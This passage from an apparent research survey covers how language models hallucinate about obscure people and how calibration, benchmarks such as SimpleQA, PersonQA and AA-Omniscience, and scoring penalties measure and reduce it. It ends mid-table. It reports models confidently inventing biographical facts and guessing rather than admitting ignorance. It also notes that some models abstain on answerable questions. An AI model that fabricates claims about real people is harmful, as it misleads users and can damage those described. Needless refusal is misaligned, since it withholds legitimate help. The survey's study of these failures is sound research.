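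So a model that fabricates a lot about invented terms will probably answer readily about rare terms too. But the correlation compares abstention rates and doesn't measure whether the answers about rare terms were right. Some of the correlation also reflects each model's general tendency to abstain.

An obscure person has true facts that a model can state correctly, get wrong or confuse with a namesake's. On an invented item, abstaining is always the best reply, so a model that always abstains gets a perfect score, even though it would be useless to somebody asking about a moderately documented researcher. Tests on invented items also leave out mistaken identity almost entirely, because their designers choose names that nobody has. If a familiar name can suppress abstention, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, a model may give worse answers about an obscure person with a common name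 than about an invented person with an unusual one.

Never having encountered a name also gives a model less reason to doubt that a person exists than to doubt that a species exists. Taxonomists record species in public databases, so a biologist who finds no trace of a species has some reason to doubt it exists. No public record covers everybody, most people have left little public text, and a model's training data contains only part of that text. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that even their search of trillions of tokens could not prove that a term does not exist. Such a search would be much weaker evidence that a person does not exist.

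Answering "There is no such person" to a question about an unfamiliar name is therefore risky. PhantomBench's judge counts a reply as an abstention if it points out a problem with the question, so a flat denial could pass. The same denial about the pharmacist in Leeds would be false, because she is real. "I don't have any information about her" is accurate in both cases.

Testing models on real people avoids these problems but requires someone who knows the facts about them. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, so he could spot false details that others couldn't check in public sources. His surname is unusual, so the test should mostly measure fabrication. Running it with volunteers who have common names would also measure mistaken identity.

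## Confidence and accuracy for well-known and obscure people

A model that answers a question about an obscure person can still report low confidence to show the user that the answer may be wrong. This is useful only if confidence falls when accuracy does. Most studies of this use questions about all kinds of entities, such as films, cities and books, and only a few use questions about people alone.

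### Calibration error and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level c that it uses,

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into K bins, often ten, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₖ (|Bₖ| / n) × |acc(Bₖ) − conf(Bₖ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₖ| is the number in bin k, acc(Bₖ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₖ) is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. Accuracy is 15 points below confidence in the first bin and equal to it in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

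Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means no better than chance. The model in the example scores 0.63.

A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. If it gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but its wrong answers look nearly certain. Many studies therefore add the Brier score, which both faults make worse. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the model's confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

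### Four sources of confidence

The first source is token probability. A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and researchers combine these into one number. *Popular but Wrong* (2025), which studies questions about entities, takes the average, while other studies take the geometric mean. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.70, the geometric mean is 0.52, and the probability of the whole answer is 0.07. In a dissertation title or a date, nearly all the uncertainty may be in one token, and averaging can hide it when the other tokens are predictable.

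A user can also ask any chatbot for its confidence as a percentage, though the reply depends somewhat on the wording. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for their confidence in each answer, using three equivalent wordings. Rewording the request moved the reported confidence across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

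Confidence can also be estimated from agreement among repeated answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, but this method misses errors that the model repeats. Meyer and colleagues collected three extra answers per question. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for the stated percentage. Collecting more than three extra answers might have narrowed that gap.

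Finally, researchers can use answers they have already checked to train a probe that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

### How a pooled score can mislead

The earlier example of a model that was wrong about every obscure person was extreme. In a milder case, a model answers 1,000 questions and states 80% confidence every time.

| Questions about | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
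|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 800 | 760 | 95% | −15 points |
| Obscure people | 200 | 40 | 20% | +60 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0 |

The pooled ECE is zero, so the model is perfectly calibrated over the whole test, but the ECE is 0.15 for famous people and 0.60 for obscure ones. The usual fix, which replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, would change nothing because the pooled accuracy at 80% confidence is already 80%. To correct this, the model needs some information about which people are obscure.

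Suppose the model gets that information and states 95% confidence for famous people and 20% for obscure ones. It is calibrated within both groups, and its AUROC over the whole test rises from 0.5 to 0.875. All of that increase comes from telling famous people from obscure ones, because right and wrong answers within each group still receive the same confidence. Someone who asks about ten obscure people would learn that about two of the answers are right, but not which ones.

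*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with a simulation. One simulated method bases its confidence on the difficulty of each question and ignores the answer, yet it has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A high AUROC on a test that mixes easy and hard questions is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect a false birthday.

### Confidence methods on PopQA

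Xia and colleagues also compared ten real methods on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with up to 123 billion parameters. They used 1,000 test questions from each of four collections, including PopQA, which has many little-known entities, and SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Source of confidence | ECE, SciQ | ECE, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
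| Token probability | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the question | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the finished answer | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Attention score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The models' stated percentages were off by an average of 61 points on PopQA, 46 points more than on SciQ. Accuracy was lower on PopQA, and the gap reached nearly 50 points. If the models were mostly overconfident on both sets, as seems likely, their stated confidence was only a few points lower on PopQA than on SciQ.

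Token probabilities were also much too high on PopQA, but they ranked the answers well. They therefore help show which answers are doubtful, information that the model's stated percentage mostly leaves out. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) found a related signal in six open models, which assigned lower probabilities to the names of rarely documented entities than to those of well-documented ones. However, these are probabilities of the names themselves, and an unusual name would be improbable whatever the model knew about the person.

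The probe on the question had an ECE of only 0.08, but it had an advantage in the comparison. The researchers trained it on checked answers from the same four collections, so it could learn how often models get such questions right. It also reads the model's activity before the answer begins, so it would give three different birthdays for the same person the same score. The attention score, a statistic computed from the model's attention patterns, had the lowest ECE of the five but was the worst at ranking answers, much like a method that assigns the average accuracy to every answer.

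These results are averages over all of PopQA, which covers people, films, books and places. They compare PopQA, which has many obscure entities, with easier collections, but do not compare obscure and famous entities within PopQA. The comparison also leaves out agreement among repeated answers.

### Newer models on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Recent models' stated confidence is much more accurate, at least on common trivia. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash had an ECE of 0.03 and Claude Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.05. Both answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, though, so giving 95% confidence for every answer would have produced a similar ECE. Their high AUROCs are better evidence, because a constant percentage would have produced an AUROC of 0.5.

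Calibration errors are large again on less familiar material. *MSQA* (2026), a set of questions in many languages about local culture, found an ECE of 0.34 for GPT-5.2, 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.59 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.68 for Qwen3-Next. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported confidence above 90%. *MSQA* describes GPT-5.2's calibration as reasonable, which is too favorable given an average gap of 34 points between confidence and accuracy. The questions are not specifically about people, but questions about a locally known poet or mayor are probably closer to these than to common trivia.

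### When few answers are right

Even excellent discrimination is of little use if a model gets hardly any answers right. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) show this in *One Score, Two Decisions*, where they asked models to diagnose real patients from their clinical findings. Most of eight small open models put the correct disease first in 33% to 41% of the less rare cases, but none did so in more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases. The models' stated confidence remained much too high.

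One of these models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, ranked its own diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.90 but correctly diagnosed only 4.3% of the ultra-rare cases. If a doctor accepted only the 10% of these diagnoses with the highest confidence, at most 43% of them could be right, even with perfect ranking. In general, if a share p of all answers is right and the user accepts a share a of them, the accuracy of the accepted answers cannot exceed p/a.

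The same limit applies to people. In the worked example, the model was right about 40 of 200 obscure people. If a user accepted 100 of the 200 answers, at least 60 would be wrong, whatever the method for estimating confidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, diagnosed up to 22% of the ultra-rare cases correctly, so the limit becomes less severe as models learn more rare facts.

### Confident errors after post-training

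Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated answers and post-training tends to make them less so. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on questions about rare entities by comparing five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after post-training. The models answered 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA and the rest from TriviaQA. The study defined a confident error as a wrong answer whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%.

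| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Confident answers that were wrong, before | Confident answers that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

The paper emphasises the number of confident errors, which rose by a factor of 10 to 35 after post-training. This is partly because the post-trained models gave two to four times as many confident answers, most of them right. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, allow for this. Before post-training, about 97% of confident answers were right, as they should be at that level of confidence. Afterwards, 74% to 89% were right.

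Confident errors were most frequent for PopQA subjects whose Wikipedia articles had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. This is consistent with what Lindsey and colleagues saw in Claude, where a name can be familiar enough to stop the model from declining to answer even though it cannot supply the fact. The result doesn't confirm that explanation, because Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the names were familiar to the models.

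Post-training also weakened the check based on repeated answers. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 after. Birthdays may be an exception, because a model with no information about a date has no obvious reason to produce one wrong date over another, whereas a model asked who directed an obscure film is likely to name the same famous director every time.

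To find out which stage of post-training increased confident errors, Huang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers had published every intermediate model. The number of confident errors rose from 63 to 258 after training on example replies, to 621 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and to 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

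They put much of the blame on the second of these stages. The method minimises

−ln σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and Δ measures how far training has raised the preferred reply's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always favours a larger gap, even when the model has no knowledge to support it. Capping the gap reduced confident errors in Mistral 7B by 35% after eight passes through the training data, but by only 2% after one pass. The missing cap therefore matters mainly in prolonged training. It also cannot explain why errors had already quadrupled in the Llama model after training on example replies.

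The paper's figures are not fully consistent. Accuracy falls after post-training in the main results but rises in a breakdown by question set. The post-trained Qwen3 8B makes 1,768 confident errors in one count and 924 in the other. Both counts show at least a tenfold increase, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. None of the models was close to the strongest commercial ones.

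### Does familiarity cause the overconfidence?

Overconfidence about obscure people has two possible causes. A model's confidence might stay roughly constant as its knowledge decreases. Or a familiar name might raise confidence, so that the worst errors involve names that appear often in the model's training data. If familiarity is the cause, confidence should be higher for more popular names even when accuracy is not.

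*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* seems at first to support a role for familiarity. It tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions whose wrong options varied in fame. The models were right 45% of the time when they chose an option of low popularity and 3% of the time when they chose a very popular one. Their average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% at every level of popularity.

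But the fall in accuracy is largely built into the test. Several of its settings make the wrong options more popular than the right one by design, and in one of the four source collections only 4% of the right answers are very popular to begin with. A model that chose at random would also be wrong nearly every time it picked a famous option. The flat confidence is more informative. Confidence should have fallen with accuracy but didn't, and it also did not rise much with popularity, although the familiarity explanation predicts that it would.

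Replacing ordinary wrong options with famous names had mixed effects on accuracy. Llama 3 8B rose from 44.9% to 45.5% and Gemma 2 9B from 29.3% to 33.6%, perhaps because some famous names were easy to rule out. Stronger models got worse, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 65.1% to 58.7%.

In another setting, where the right answer was "None of the above", models chose it only 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. The remaining 55% went to two obscure names, or about 27% each, so the famous name had only a modest advantage over either of them. The main error was choosing any name at all. These questions covered entities in general, not just people, and their multiple-choice format supplied names that a user's open question would not.

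In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of fame using only questions about people. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists with Wikipedia articles. Each question gave both names, a description that fitted both, and one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, although Gemini had helped to write the questions.

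The researchers scored each scientist's fame using the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia article. All eight model settings made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas models that simply preferred famous names would be expected to make more.

| Model | Errors when the wrong scientist was more famous | Errors otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
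| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

This makes sense if the models knew more about the famous scientist and could therefore rule that person out. But ignorance doesn't explain all the errors. In 61% of Claude's errors at low reasoning, the model answered both relevant facts correctly when the researchers asked about them separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that strong associations, such as those between a person and an institution or award, override the decisive fact, but they could not inspect the training data to confirm this.

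This is good evidence against a simple preference for famous people, but it concerns which name a model chooses. The researchers did not measure the commercial models' confidence. A familiar name may still make a model more willing to answer an open question, as the experiments on Claude and Gemma suggest. The evidence on confidence itself better fits the first explanation, that confidence falls too little as a model knows less about a person.

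### Tests that use people only

Meyer and colleagues ran one of the few tests of language models' confidence in claims about people. They had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Another model compared the claims with each person's Wikipedia article and marked 20 claims as false. The researchers checked those 20 claims and overturned the model's verdict on 15 of them.

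In the final count, the article supported 83 claims, contradicted five and left 12 unsettled. Average confidence was higher for the supported claims (92%) than for the contradicted ones (83%), although one contradicted claim had a confidence of at least 90%. Five errors are far too few to measure calibration. The unsettled claims may matter more for obscure people, whose biographies usually contain many statements that no public source can confirm. The model also selected which claims to make, so it could omit a birthday if its confidence was low, but a user might ask for that birthday.

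Discrimination was weaker on the scientist questions. Hu and colleagues tried to detect the errors of Llama 3.1 8B with several standard methods. Methods based on repeated answers had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58, and those based on internal activity had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66. The two probes had reached 0.82 and 0.88 on PopQA. The models and question formats differ, but part of the gap may arise because PopQA mixes easy and hard questions, so a probe can score well by recognising the hard ones. Recognising hard questions helps less when every question asks the model to choose between two similar scientists. A method given both scientists' full profiles after the model had answered reached 0.99.

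Nobody seems to have published calibration results specifically for people, grouped by how well known they are. Researchers could use PopQA for a first attempt, limited to people who have Wikipedia articles.

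## Scoring wrong answers against "I don't know"

A model that has little confidence in an answer can say "I don't know" instead. Most of the tests developers use to compare models count only right answers, which gives developers less reason to train models to do this. Some tests also report a "hallucination rate", but organisations divide the errors by different totals, so the same answers can give a rate of 40% or 89%.

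### One set of answers, three error rates

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single right answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for seven models without web access, and Kalai and colleagues compare two of them to show that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, at 24%, but it was wrong on 75% and abstained on only 1%.

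The table adds two more models from the system card and divides each model's errors in three ways.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Errors, share of all questions | Errors, share of attempted questions | Errors, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
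| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 58% | 31% | 74% | 35% |

Dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions gives the chance that someone who asks a question gets a false answer. Dividing it by attempted questions gives the chance that a given answer is false, which is what a user shown a birthday needs to know. Dividing it by the questions not answered correctly shows how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer.

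The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. When GPT-5-thinking-nano, the smallest of the four, gives an answer, it is wrong 74% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-5-thinking. But if errors are divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, the small model looks much more reliable (35% against 89%). OpenAI's published SimpleQA rates use all questions as the denominator, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the questions not answered correctly, so their figures aren't comparable.

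None of these error rates means much without the model's accuracy. A model that always abstains makes no errors. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on the other has an error rate of 1% by two of the definitions and 100% by the third.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 1,000 private citizens whom a model has never encountered. A model that guesses will get about three right and 997 wrong, which gives it a higher accuracy than a model that abstains and gets none right. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing scores higher on average than abstaining on any test that gives zero for both abstentions and errors, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

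They also checked ten widely used evaluations from four leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a grader might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 for being unhelpful, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

Penalising errors changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

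p − L(1 − p)

This is better than abstaining when it is greater than zero, which means

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so a model should always guess. Giving credit equal to the threshold for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentives, and Kalai and colleagues find it simpler to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

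For the birthday of someone the model has never encountered, the chance p that a guess is right is 1/365. Guessing raises the expected score only if the penalty L for a wrong answer is below 1/364, so even a penalty of a hundredth of a point favours abstaining. With a penalty of 1, each guess loses 0.99 points on average. Partial knowledge hardly helps, because a model that knew only that Adam Kalai was born in autumn would still have about one chance in 91 of naming the day. A test that accepts only an exact date would give no credit for the reply "in autumn".

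The threshold matters more for people in the middle of the popularity ranking. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about a researcher's birthday, answering earns an average of 0.2 points with a penalty of 1 but loses 0.6 with a penalty of 3, so whether it should answer depends on how harmful a wrong date would be.

The rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. The last section described a model that stated 80% confidence in every answer but was right about 95% of famous people and 20% of obscure ones. A penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75%, so this model would answer every question, gaining 640 points on the 800 about famous people and losing 440 on the 200 about obscure people. A penalty improves answers about obscure people only if the model's confidence falls when it knows less about them, and the evidence so far suggests that confidence often falls too little.

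### What happens when the question states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. To test whether this would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces hallucination, they ran four models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without a simple consistency check. With the check, the model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

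Each arrow in the table goes from the result without the check to the result with it. The error rates are shares of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Errors, no rule stated | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a penalty of 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with a penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
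| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude. But it lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Once the question stated the rule, the check raised every model's score.

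The experiment supports penalizing wrong answers more clearly than it supports telling models about the penalty. The check also improved every score when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models, so a hidden penalty would have given developers the same reason to adopt the check. Stating the penalty separately helped models abstain more sensibly, even without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

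The small gains in the "told to guess" column came from a different method than the one that lowered accuracy. Abstaining has no benefit when wrong answers aren't penalized, so in that condition the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers.

The models generally abstained more as the stated credit for abstaining rose, but they were still quite overconfident under harsher penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

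A rerun of the two small OpenAI models shows how much an instruction can change results. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of the questions and wrong on 20.8%, while o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. (These figures differ from the system card's, so results on the same test depend on the set-up.) When told to guess, GPT-5-mini reached 21.8% and overtook o4-mini, which scored 20.2%, but GPT-5-mini's errors rose to 76.7%. Its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong ones by 56, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right. At that rate, abstaining is better whenever the penalty for an error is more than about a tenth of the credit for a right answer.

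Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions with no stated rule are more realistic, because users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. The developer therefore has to choose a default. OpenAI's published guidance only ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits that ranking. A penalty of 0.05, for example, would allow a model to answer when it was only 5% sure.

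### PersonQA and OpenAI's later tests

OpenAI has used PersonQA, a test made up entirely of questions about people. Willison's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* quotes the results OpenAI published in April 2025. The results attracted attention because the newer o3 hallucinated at twice the rate of the older o1.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
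| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | −12 |

The last two columns assume that both figures are shares of all questions and that the model abstained on the rest. OpenAI described PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but shares of attempted answers should add up to 100%, and these figures don't.

On that reading, o3 answered 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. o3 was both right and wrong more often than o1, which matches OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall. o3 scores higher than o1 only if the penalty for an error is below about 0.7 points. o4-mini scores lower than o1 at any penalty because it was right less often and wrong three times as often.

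Willison could find no further details of the test, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how obscure the people in it were. When OpenAI reported hallucination results for GPT-5 four months later, it used other tests instead of PersonQA.

The figures for newer OpenAI models are even harder to interpret. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September with a stated hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, changed the figure to 2% within hours, and then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions.

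Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for the same model. Both results could be correct, because the questions differ and the denominators probably do too. Both show a large improvement on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 12.2% on OpenAI's test and 92% on Artificial Analysis's. But neither figure measures how often GPT-6 Astra is wrong about people.

### Grading biographies claim by claim

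In their 2023 paper introducing FActScore, Min and colleagues found that language models made more errors in biographies of more obscure people.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 and four other models on FActScore's prompts. One copy of o3 listed the claims in each biography, and another searched the web and marked each claim as true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports that between 1.0% and 5.7% of the models' claims were wrong when the models could also search. These rates are low, but they come from biographies of notable people and are weak evidence of how accurate the models are from memory alone. OpenAI did not break the rates down by how obscure the people were.

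An error rate per claim also looks better than the same result per biography. If a biography has 30 claims and errors occur independently, a rate of 5.7% gives an 83% chance of at least one false claim, and a rate of 1.0% gives a 26% chance. A model can lower its rate by adding safe statements. Three false claims out of ten make 30%, but the same three among 30 make 10%, and the person described is no better off. If the model abstains, it makes no claims, so the rate is undefined.

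The grader adds some uncertainty. In a separate test on real ChatGPT conversations, human reviewers agreed with OpenAI's automated grader on only 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader had usually caught errors the humans missed. That may be true, but disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with the rates under discussion, which are a few per cent.

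### One researcher checks his own biography

For MonperrusBench, software researcher Martin Monperrus of KTH in Stockholm sent models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in each reply. The study's text gives the number of models as 29, but its full ranking has 33 entries, 13 of them with no errors.

The errors were mostly the kind that only he or a close colleague would notice. He finished his doctorate in 2008, but some models gave 2007 or 2009. He did his postdoctoral work in Darmstadt, but models placed him at McGill, Inria and Gothenburg. Five models each invented a different name and acronym for his research group. Grok 4 made nine errors, including awards he never won and a photography hobby he does not have.

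Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 made no errors, GPT-5.1 made two, and GPT-5.2 made none. Gemini 2.0 Flash made none, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro made four. Each model gave only one reply, all about the same man, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The study also uses raw error counts, which favours short replies. The shortest reply, from GPT-5-nano, had no errors, while the longest, from GPT-OSS 20B, was eight times as long and had at least ten. GPT-5-nano's SimpleQA accuracy was only 11%, so its lack of errors here probably reflects how little it said. One Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepted this as true but considered it a different kind of failure.

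He regards himself as representative of average individuals, but he seems better documented than most, since he has published papers and software that many models could name. The method would work for less documented people if they agreed to take part, though it would still require their time. Gemini 3 Pro found 88% of the known errors in the biographies when given a list of them, but this kind of automatic check cannot find a false claim that the person has not already identified.

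### Current models on AA-Omniscience

The best recent figures on how often models guess come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models have no web access, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. It does not say how much better. The hallucination rate is

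wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

so it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Models have improved quickly since then. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026.

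| Model | Hallucination rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | v1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | v1.1 |
| Command A+ | 14% | v1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% | v1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | original |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 follows from its accuracy of 68% and net score of 46, which imply that it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it is much more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain. The next table shows these results under different penalties.

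| Penalty for an error | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Fable is the better choice only if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. It might abstain more if the prompt stated a high penalty, so the last two rows may understate its score. A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself either. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in September 2026, and it must have abstained on nearly every question it could not answer.

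It is harder to say how these models would do on questions about obscure people. AA-Omniscience has no category for people and does not sort its questions by how well documented their subjects are. Its questions come from authoritative publications, whereas many facts about private citizens are not on record anywhere. Abstention can also vary greatly by subject. In Brzezinka's study, Gemma 4 abstained far more often on people than on cities. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% could therefore be much too high or much too low for people.

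The grading rules suit professional facts better than personal ones. Jackson and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if the model writes that it does not know the answer, even if it then suggests one. In their example, a model writes that it does not know which philosopher proposed a thought experiment but names two who might have, which is helpful. Under the same rule, a model could write that it did not know why a pharmacist had left her job but that it might have been for theft, and the test would record no error.

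A test on people could keep the penalty for wrong answers and fix most of these problems by grouping its subjects by how well documented they are and counting damaging suggestions as errors. The published results should also include the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each group, so that readers can calculate any rate they need.

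## Methods that make a model abstain

A penalty for wrong answers gives developers a reason to make their models abstain, but they still need a way to determine when a model should. Methods range from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining the model. All of them need a signal that separates questions the model can answer correctly from those it cannot, and that signal is often weak for questions about obscure people.

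### An instruction in the prompt

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the prompt such as "If you don't know, reply 'unknown'". This can be used with any chatbot, but in NameRank some models followed such an instruction often and others never did. Across all the models, Li and Shi found the most abstentions for the groups that few models recognised and almost none for laureates, so models at least tended to abstain more about people they were less likely to know.

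In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer "I don't know" when it was uncertain. It still got 71% of PopQA questions wrong and abstained on only about 8%.

Other models become too cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 questions, some of which lacked the evidence needed for an answer. Given only an instruction to abstain, the models never answered when they should have abstained, but they also abstained on 10% of the answerable questions.

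### Ten answers to one question

Repeated sampling asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known version. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates

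H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. This is the simpler form of semantic entropy, which needs only the text of the answers. H is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups.

Suppose a mid-career computer scientist works at the University of Leeds and has a doctorate from Utrecht. A user asks where she did her doctorate, and the system samples ten answers.

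| Group | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | "University of Edinburgh" (three times), "She did her PhD at Edinburgh" | 0.4 |
| Leeds | "University of Leeds" (twice), "Leeds" | 0.3 |
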